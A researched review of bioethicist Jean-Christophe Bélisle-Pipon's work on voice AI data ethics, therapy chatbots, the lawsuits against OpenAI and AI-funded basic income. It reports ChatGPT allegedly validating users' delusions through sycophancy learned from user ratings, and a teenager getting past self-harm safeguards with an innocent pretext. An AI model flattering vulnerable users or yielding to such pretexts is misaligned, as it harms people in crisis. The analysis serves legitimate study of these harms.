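In 2024 Bélisle-Pipon, Ravitsky, Bensoussan and others published a study of what would make voice AI in health care ethical and trustworthy. They consulted voice AI experts, clinicians, patients and other stakeholders, according to the Hastings Center's *What Would Make Voice AI in Health Care Ethical and Trustworthy?* The study stresses transparency, informed consent, privacy, fairness, inclusivity and user trust.

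Two of the items on that list conflict in the project's own data. To protect privacy, the team merges some answers that very few participants gave into broader categories. This makes people with unusual characteristics harder to identify, but also makes it harder to check whether a model works for them.

Companies face weaker demands for openness than a publicly funded project does. In *Voice is the New Blood* (2025), Blatter, Gallois and colleagues, including Bélisle-Pipon, analysed the language on the public websites of 25 start-ups that sell voice AI for health care. Bélisle-Pipon had also used a company's website as evidence in his earlier work on the erectile dysfunction campaign. The start-ups consistently presented their products as effective, reliable and safe, but their descriptions of the voice data behind those products varied widely. Many gave no description, so a doctor reading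 their sites cannot tell whether the company tested its product on patients like hers.

Blatter and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of clear standards and regulatory guidance, which start-ups cannot control. That seems too generous, because a company does not need a standard to state how many people it recorded, in which languages and with what consent. Readers also cannot tell from a website why a company left something out.

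Interviews give a better idea of the reasons. For *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, Yuhan, Swain and colleagues (2026) approached 27 companies and spoke to representatives of 11. Several said their data or methods were proprietary, so commercial secrecy is at least part of the explanation. Approaches to consent and ethics review varied widely. A French company asked for written consent although the law allowed implied consent. An American company recorded workers as a mandatory part of occupational health screening, without asking for consent or seeking ethics review, and its representative did not know what a research ethics board was.

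Some of the interviewers had a stake in the subject because they belong to the Bridge2AI voice consortium, which promotes its own standards. The interviewers disclose this and add that recruiting through the consortium's network probably favoured companies already interested in ethics. If so, practices may well be worse among the 16 companies that did not reply.

### Is consent dead?

Bélisle-Pipon and Ravitsky gave their four-page article in *The American Journal of Bioethics* a drastic title, *Consent is dead, long live ethical oversight* (2025), but in the milder subtitle they propose "integrating ethically sourced data into demonstrated consent models". Demonstrated consent is a proposal for biobanks in which a blockchain would record each use of a donated sample and a language model would explain those uses to the donor. This would keep donors much better informed than a form they signed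 years earlier.

The review with Malo contains most of the reasons for thinking consent is not enough for voice data. Researchers struggle to explain in advance how a future leak could harm someone. People who agree to continuous recording cannot know which conversations they will later want to keep private. A microphone also picks up family members and passers-by, and asking all of them for permission is impractical and could force patients to reveal their illness. Giving the person who signs the form better information would help with the first problem but do little for the bystanders.

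Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, drew a similar conclusion at a 2024 symposium on voice AI. According to *Interactive Panel Summaries of the 2024 Voice AI Symposium* (Bélisle-Pipon, Anibal and colleagues, 2025), she argued that privacy protection should rely less on individual rights and more on the duties of organizations that hold data, backed by technical safeguards, contracts and active enforcement. This approach is attractive because a hospital or company can assess a security risk far better than a patient can.

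However, these arguments show only that consent is insufficient, not that it is dead. The problem of bystanders could also be a reason to record less. Oversight can also take decisions away from the people it protects. A committee may approve a use that some participants would have refused, and the voice project's published terms do not provide for asking them about a particular request. At the same symposium, Joseph Yracheta of the Native BioData Consortium described another arrangement, in which individuals and the Cheyenne River Lakota Nation both have significant control over data. Oversight there comes from a body that can claim to represent the people concerned, which a committee of experts cannot easily do.

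In practice, the voice project asks participants for consent at the start, then relies on review, access rules and the committee to oversee what follows. This arrangement is sensible and much less radical than the title suggests.

*Ethical sourcing in the context of health data supply chain management* (2025), which Bélisle-Pipon wrote with the research ethicist Camille Nebeker and others, extends the concern beyond the moment of consent. Data are ethically sourced when their collection, sharing and reuse all meet stated ethical conditions. The paper uses "value sensitive design", a method of building the values of the people affected into a system from the start.

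The comparison with a supply chain is partly helpful. A hospital can ask how a developer obtained its recordings, just as a coffee buyer can ask how a supplier treated the farmers. But unlike coffee, a dataset can be copied and reused by thousands of people for decades. A certificate of good origin is therefore little evidence that later uses are acceptable, so someone has to keep checking them.

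### Who may infer what

SFU traces Bélisle-Pipon's idea of inferential sovereignty to his work on the voice project's governance. The idea is that rules for data should deal mainly with who has a say over the conclusions others can draw about a person, and who gains from them. Suppose a woman with a paralysed vocal fold records a few sentences for research on voice disorders. Another team later trains a model to detect depression and runs it on her recording. The team now has an estimate of her mental health that she never offered and may not want to exist, even though nobody has learned her name or leaked her file, and her consent to research may cover the new study.

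If a company turns the depression model into a product, an insurer might also use it on callers who never contributed to the dataset. The participant's consent does not cover them. The access agreement's ban on harming "specific populations" might cover such a use, but its provisions on security and destruction concern the data rather than the model, and the company could keep the profits.

Something close to this is already happening in clinics. Yuhan and colleagues report that the start-up Canary Speech is working with Microsoft to add vocal biomarkers to Dragon Copilot, software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The aim is to detect mental health and cognitive conditions early, which could help patients whose conditions doctors would otherwise miss. But a patient who agrees to automatic note-taking has not obviously agreed to a screening test. *Regulating the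 drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on such software, quotes a British hospital leaflet that promises a "fully secure environment", but secure storage does not limit what the software may infer.

Bélisle-Pipon co-authored *The doctor will polygraph you now* (Anibal, Gunkel and colleagues, 2024), which tested the use of AI to check whether patients are telling the truth. The researchers took recordings of 44 Bridge2AI patients who had voice or respiratory disorders and no history of smoking, and selected the 17 with the most abnormal voices. To protect the patients, they had a language model generate three synthetic sets of acoustic measurements for each. They then asked ten language models to judge whether each of the 51 synthetic patients smoked, given the patient's own report and the measurements.

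Half of the models gave the measurements more weight than the patient's word in most cases. The team then added a hypothetical prediction from a real type of smoking detector, and nine of the ten models favoured the technology over the patient at least 90 percent of the time. In the detector's published evaluation, about a third of the men it flagged as smokers did not smoke, so it did not deserve such trust. Telling the models about the patients' illnesses, which could explain their unusual voices, reduced the bias in some cases but did not remove it.

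The experiment shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it would. The team chose voices likely to cause a conflict and relied on the models' own reports of what they had given weight to. Some models gave more weight to the sound but still concluded that the patient did not smoke. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The ethical argument depends less on these results. Anibal and colleagues argue that checking a patient's word by machine is disrespectful even when the machine is right, so anyone who wants to do it must show a substantial benefit to patients, and saving an insurer money would not count.

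Inferential sovereignty would go further and give someone the power to refuse, but it is hard to decide who. *Health data sovereignty*, a critique of the broader concept, points out that there is no agreement on who should be sovereign over health data, and warns that powerful institutions can claim to speak for people whose interests they do not know. The same objection applies to inferential sovereignty. If each person decides, she has to rule on inferences that nobody has yet thought of, which is the problem that made consent inadequate. If a committee decides, inferential sovereignty is simply oversight. Patients with a voice disorder have no government that can decide for them, as members of a tribal nation do. The idea identifies a real gap in rules that focus on names and files, but nobody can apply it until it is clear who should decide.

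### The VOCAL Initiative and the end of the funding period

Some of these disputes are hard to settle because the field lacks shared definitions and methods. If a company records its patients in a clinic and its healthy volunteers at home, a model may appear to detect the disease when it is only telling the rooms apart. Bélisle-Pipon co-leads the International VOCAL Initiative, which is writing consensus definitions and development protocols for vocal biomarkers. Regulators do not yet have these. He also sits on the founding steering committee of the International Society for Vocal Biomarkers. Agreed protocols would make products easier to compare and remove one excuse for the lack of information on start-ups' websites, though companies would still need a reason to follow them.

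Bridge2AI's planned four years ended in 2026, and SFU says he led the ethics work from 2022 to 2026. Data releases have continued, and the children's dataset more than doubled in size on 19 October 2026. The team plans to add participants recorded with a newer app. The adult team may also release more written answers after ethics review. SFU still lists him as chair of the access committee, which will review requests for as long as the recordings remain available.

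## Chatbots, tech power and public advice (2023 to 2026)

While working on voice data, Bélisle-Pipon returned to therapeutic misconception, which he had first studied in drug marketing, and applied it to people who treat a chatbot as a therapist. His first graduate student, Zoha Khawaja, led the resulting paper. SFU counts more than 320 citations of it, including in seven lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

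### Mistaking a chatbot for a therapist

*Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) discusses five products that companies built specifically for mental health, and mentions ChatGPT only in passing. Woebot, Wysa, Anna and MoodFit all draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to question unhelpful thoughts. Therachat is a journal that patients fill in between sessions and that reports their moods to their therapist.

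They explain the problem through an invented patient, Jane, who has depression and anxiety. She has lost her job and lives far from her therapist. The therapist suggests a chatbot that costs $10 a month and will track Jane's moods, offer CBT and alert the therapist to any major change. Jane improves at first. Then a new job makes her anxious, and she tells the chatbot she is thinking about suicide. It responds with exercises, reading and hotline numbers, and notifies the therapist, who calls her. Jane is disappointed that the chatbot did not give her the care she needed.

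This example is odd because the chatbot did what the therapist had said it would do, and the safeguard worked. But it illustrates well how someone like Jane can still expect a chatbot to replace therapy after the therapist has explained its role.

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon blame marketing first. Woebot's website stated that the FDA had not evaluated or approved the product and that it should not replace clinical care. But it also stated that traditional care is not always available and presented Woebot as a way to avoid waiting lists. Grodniewicz and Hohol (2023), in *Waiting for a digital therapist*, had noticed the same inconsistency. Woebot called itself an "ally", not a therapist, but advertised that it had no appointments or waiting rooms, which invites comparison with a therapist rather than a self-help book.

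The second cause is the bond a user feels with the program, which they call a digital therapeutic alliance. A good relationship with a human therapist makes therapy more effective, so developers have a reason to imitate one. In one study, users described Woebot as a real person who showed concern, even though it had reminded them that it was not a person. This bond may lead users to confide more than they should. Many of these apps fall outside US health privacy law because they count as wellness products, and a company may sell information that users assumed was confidential.

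The paper's other two causes are bias and a false sense of autonomy. A chatbot trained mostly on one population may give poor advice to everyone else. And a person who manages an illness alone with an app because they lack affordable care may feel independent while that lack goes unaddressed. Both are real problems, but bias fits the concept badly, because a chatbot that gives worse advice to some groups is faulty even for a user who knows exactly what it is.

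Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon want honest marketing, regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, and clear information about what happens to users' data. They also want users to help design the products, clinicians to oversee them and governments to monitor them. The reminders look like the weakest of these remedies, since the Woebot users formed a bond with the chatbot despite receiving them. Access to a human therapist would do more, but the people most likely to rely on a chatbot are those without that access. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon acknowledge this difficulty, noting that a dissatisfied user who stops using the chatbot may end up with no care.

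### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In November 2025 two US legal organizations, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Four concern people who died by suicide, including a 17-year-old, and three concern people who survived delusional episodes. Bélisle-Pipon interprets the complaints in the 2026 opinion article *Fatal deception*.

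The main addition to the 2023 argument is sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with their users. Woebot's users might expect too much of a limited program, whereas ChatGPT can discuss anything, remembers earlier conversations and, according to the complaints, confirmed beliefs that a therapist would have challenged. Bélisle-Pipon argues that this harm results from a design that puts engagement before safety rather than from a malfunction.

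According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Jacob Irwin, the Wisconsin cybersecurity worker came to believe he had invented faster-than-light travel, and ChatGPT assured him that his theory held up. At the height of the episode, he sent 1,460 messages in 48 hours. He spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals, and a psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

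The organization's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Allan Brooks, an Ontario entrepreneur, contains the best evidence of sycophancy. Brooks believed he had discovered a new mathematics and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. An independent investigator later ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on one long conversation containing more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The classifiers flagged 83 percent of those messages for excessive validation and about 86 percent for unwavering agreement. OpenAI had also admitted that an April 2025 update made the model more sycophantic, after the company began training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

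Bélisle-Pipon leaves out how Brooks's episode ended. Brooks described his discoveries to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero. That answer began to free him from the delusion. Gemini had the advantage of a fresh conversation, but the episode suggests that the fault lay in a particular product and an exchange that had run for weeks, not in general-purpose chatbots as a class.

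The article is also inconsistent about blame. It accuses developers of "actively weaponizing" a psychological weakness, but later says they "inadvertently" built a machine that validates delusions. The second description better fits the evidence about user ratings. A company that trains a model to earn users' approval can end up with one that flatters them without wanting anyone to become deluded, though it is still responsible for checking for this.

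### What the lawyers cite the paper for

The Irwin and Brooks complaints contain the same sentence, which cites the 2023 paper. It says that confusing a chatbot with a therapist or close friend can worsen mental health problems or create new ones, particularly when the relationship involves "overreliance, role confusion" and the reinforcement of vulnerable thoughts. The paper supports the points about overreliance and role confusion. It offers little support for the point about reinforcement, because Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon worried that chatbots would respond inadequately to distress and did not discuss chatbots that agree too readily.

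Bélisle-Pipon writes that all seven filings cite the paper and calls them a "grim substantiation" of its approach, which goes too far. The same organizations brought all seven cases and reused the passage in at least these two, so the number of citations means little, and a citation in a complaint shows only that lawyers found a paper useful. The same passage also cites a meta-analysis as a source on the risks, although that study is about how well chatbots relieve depression and anxiety. Bélisle-Pipon does warn that no court had ruled on the allegations when he wrote.

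Other research makes the mechanism plausible. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), by psychiatrists at Oxford and others, describes a feedback loop in which an agreeable chatbot and a vulnerable person's biases strengthen a false belief. No one knows how often this happens. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed someone's mental health, but self-selected reports cannot show how common such harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. The Brooks complaint cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania, though some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT.

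### Hard limits

*Fatal deception* asks for stronger measures than the 2023 paper did:

- Regulators should restrict words such as "coach" and "confidant" in marketing, and require permanent disclaimers.
- In risky conversations, the chatbot should state that it is an AI and refuse to validate the user.
- Companies should cap very heavy use, for example by limiting messages over 48 hours.
- AI should only supplement human care, and pass crises on to people.
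- Chatbots should refuse requests related to self-harm or violence as firmly as they refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

The cap is the most practical of these. It would have interrupted Irwin without requiring anyone to judge his state of mind. It would do less for Zane Shamblin, whose final conversation before his suicide lasted about four hours. Disclaimers are weaker still because people in crisis are the least able to weigh a tool's limitations, as *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) points out.

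Bélisle-Pipon's comparison with copyright is effective as criticism because it shows that OpenAI can make its model refuse requests when it wants to, but it is less helpful as a guide to design. A program can recognize a request for song lyrics fairly easily, but people who intend to harm themselves may hide it. The 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey, allegedly got past the safeguards by giving an innocent reason for his request. A stricter model could have refused anyway, and should have become more cautious when his next questions also suggested self-harm. But a model that ends every conversation about suicide would also cut off people who have finally said how they feel.

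Human oversight is difficult at the scale of chatbot use. The Brooks complaint reports OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No health system has staff available to respond to them. Oversight can also conflict with privacy. The 2023 paper warned that users who expect confidentiality might find that a company had reported them to the authorities. The 2026 article, however, criticizes OpenAI for banning the account of the suspect in the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months before the attack without telling the police. A threshold for reporting could reconcile the two positions, but Bélisle-Pipon does not propose one.

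### Benefit and misconception together

Controlled trials have reported more favourable results for chatbots. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They assigned 106 to use Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. In the Therabot group, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent and anxiety symptoms by 31 percent, clearly more than in the waiting-list group. *Chatbots Vs Health*, published by Humanist Perspectives, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 14 randomized trials that also found improvements in depression and anxiety.

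These results do not refute *Fatal deception*. Therabot's developers built it for treatment and monitored the conversations, while the lawsuits concern a general-purpose product that people used alone for months. A trial of this size would also probably miss rare disasters. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, there would be about a 90 percent chance of no cases among 106 users. A comparison with a waiting list also doesn't show that a chatbot works as well as a therapist, or better than a good workbook.

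A chatbot can help people who have misconceptions about it. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon themselves credit Woebot and Wysa with reducing symptoms, but someone can feel better after a month with Wysa and still wrongly believe that it is bound by confidentiality or will respond properly in an emergency.

It is harder to say whether the benefit depends on the misconception. Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, following Grodniewicz and Hohol, suggest that a more deceptive bond is also more effective. If so, the constant reminders they recommend could make treatment less effective. A trial could test this by giving two groups the same chatbot, with frequent reminders for only one.

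Users' accounts give mixed support to Bélisle-Pipon's concerns. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, an interview study of people who used chatbots for their mental health, one man said that the chatbot had made him more comfortable about seeing a human therapist, the opposite of the isolation that Bélisle-Pipon fears. But in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists*, some students showed an almost pure form of therapeutic misconception, believing that AI could offer therapy like a professional's because it generated more suitable advice.

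### Auditing chatbots and scoring compassion

According to SFU, Bélisle-Pipon's lab has built a method for auditing how chatbots behave with users over time. The university's description includes no procedure or results, so it is impossible to judge how well the method works. Auditing behaviour over time makes sense because Brooks's trouble developed over weeks.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), by other researchers, shows what such an audit can involve. It had a language model play users with different vulnerabilities and intentions, and recorded how nine chatbots responded. This lets researchers test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. However, each conversation lasted at most ten turns, and a chatbot that behaves well for ten turns may not do so after a thousand messages, when its memory is full of the user's beliefs. Longer audits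 would need a simulated user whose beliefs change as plausibly as a real person's, which is difficult to check.

Bélisle-Pipon also created the Compassion-Sensitive AI Framework. SFU says the framework's index scores whether a use of AI "treats people as worth caring for", and that he is testing it with partners in Québec's health network. The framework appears to address who gets a machine instead of a human when they ask for care, a question the chatbot papers leave open. A hospital could use a polite, accurate chatbot and still treat patients badly if only the poorer ones had to talk to it.

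Without seeing the index's items and weights, nobody outside the project can tell whether it would detect that. A single score could also let a hospital offset the loss of human contact with better marks for something easier, such as a friendly tone. The framework will be more convincing if its scores agree with patients' reports of how the hospital treated them.

### Basic income as symbolic violence

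In *AI, universal basic income, and power* (2025), Bélisle-Pipon turned from the products to their owners. He examined remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. In 2016 Altman was fairly confident that some national version of it would come as technology eliminated jobs and created wealth. That year Musk said automation would probably lead to a basic income, and in 2024 he said that in a "benign scenario" nobody would have a job and everyone would have a "universal high income".

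Symbolic violence is the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for domination that needs no force because the people it disadvantages accept the ideas behind it as natural. Bélisle-Pipon argues that the case for basic income works this way. It makes AI's takeover of work seem inevitable and AI's owners seem generous. If the public accepts a modest payment as a fair exchange, it stops asking why so few people own the technology. He adds that the owners' reasoning is utilitarian, weighing AI's total benefits against its harms, and that a basic income is supposed to make the benefits outweigh the harms while leaving the gap between owners and everyone else in place.

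He also cites a study that Altman helped fund. Between 2020 and 2023, OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month and a control group $50 a month. The money helped recipients pay for essentials such as rent and food, but did not significantly improve their job quality, education or overall health. He concludes that basic income alone is unlikely to make up for the economic effects of AI.

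The study is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it took place in an economy that still had jobs and did not test what happens when AI eliminates them. Help with rent and food is also much of what supporters promise. In his argument about symbolic violence, Bélisle-Pipon counts public acceptance of basic income as a failure to see the domination behind it, but he does not say how informed agreement would differ. A policy can also be good even if the people who recommend it have selfish motives.

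Supporters of basic income can accept much of his criticism of Altman and Musk. He quotes the journalist Oshan Jarow, who thinks the movement should drop its speculation about AI and defend basic income as "an effective anti-poverty tool". He also cites Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght, two of the best-known advocates of basic income, as his source for the view of "critics" that it may leave inequalities untouched. Van Parijs has long argued that an unconditional income gives people the power to refuse bad jobs. This argument answers the charge that basic income does nothing about power, at least while employers still need workers.

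Bélisle-Pipon's worry is most convincing if AI does most of the work, because threatening to quit would then give workers little bargaining power, and people would depend on whoever controls the payments. He is also right that people worldwide supply the data for AI and feel its effects, while Altman spoke of a payment "at a national scale". Bélisle-Pipon would prefer progressive taxes on the wealth AI creates, retraining, stronger labour law and shared control of the technology. Most of this is compatible with a basic income, which progressive taxes could fund.

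### Machines that work as intended

Bélisle-Pipon writes little about the fear that people could lose control of AI altogether. In the basic income paper, he declines to go "so far as to say" that AI may threaten humanity's survival, but in the next paragraph he concedes that it potentially could. He also wrote a 2024 paper on the subject, *AI and the falling sky*, with Nancy Jecker, Ravitsky and others. He usually focuses on who has power over AI, and he expects that power to go to companies and governments.

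In *Fatal deception*, he argues that safety matters even more when machines work as intended than when they "go rogue". He calls the alleged harms a failure of product design and ethics, not of alignment "in the abstract technical sense". The distinction is less clear than he suggests. A model that learns to flatter because users reward flattery has learned something its developers did not want, which is a standard alignment problem. His remedies, such as firm refusals and outside oversight, would also appeal to people who worry about losing control of AI.

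He comes closest to that worry in *When AI Rents Humans*, a commentary for the bioethics blog Impact Ethics. AI agents have begun to hire people for physical tasks, and he warns that health care could become a series of gig jobs directed by algorithms. Even there, he is concerned with the effects on care and workers, not with whether anyone could switch the agents off.

### Ethics from the inside

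Bélisle-Pipon calls his approach embedded bioethics. He joins the teams that build or use a technology while they can still change the main decisions, as he did in Bridge2AI. SFU describes the approach as "productive friction", meaning that an ethicist should slow a project down enough for people to think. Michael Smith Health Research BC, the province's health research funder, says he works this way in research, clinical, industry and policy settings.

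An ethicist who works inside a project may lose independence. He depends on the team for access and perhaps for funding and publications, and he may come to see the project's problems as the team does. Bélisle-Pipon's early work gives reasons to worry about this, since he argued that people should know who pays for health information and what those funders stand to gain. According to SFU, his lab wrote the voice project's rules for sharing data and he chairs the committee that applies them, so he is poorly placed to judge whether the rules are good.

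An outside ethicist has more freedom but may arrive after the team has collected the data and signed the contracts. Embedded work therefore seems worth the risk if someone else reviews it, and if the ethicist can publish disagreements and has some power to stop a release. Without that power, the ethicist's objections may only improve the project's reputation.

The same question applies to his policy advice. According to SFU, he headed the group that advised CIHR on using AI to write and review grant applications, and he drafted the terms of reference for the agency's ethics advisory committee. CIHR had funded his own fellowship, which is normal for a Canadian health researcher. He also co-wrote the Canadian Association of Chiefs of Police's principles for the responsible use of AI. Independence matters more here because police chiefs have an interest in keeping useful tools, and the people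 police watch or misidentify with those tools bear most of the risk.

In *Dr Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon receives Michael Smith Scholar Award* (2025), SFU announced support for his research on governing health AI over its whole lifecycle, an idea he had proposed in his 2021 paper on health technology assessment. The award runs until 2030. In the project description, published in September 2025, he called the work more urgent because "global calls for AI deregulation grow". He hopes AI will improve access to care in remote parts of British Columbia, where chatbots are also most likely to replace therapists because no therapist is within reach.

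He also makes these arguments to the public, in French and English. On 7 June 2023, five months before their paper appeared, he and Khawaja published an Impact Ethics commentary on misconceptions about chatbots. He is Radio-Canada's AI and society columnist for British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan, Yukon and the Northwest Territories, and he comments on AI for English-language broadcasters. He also chairs the board of Théâtre la Seizième, a French-language theatre company in British Columbia, and has written plays about AI.
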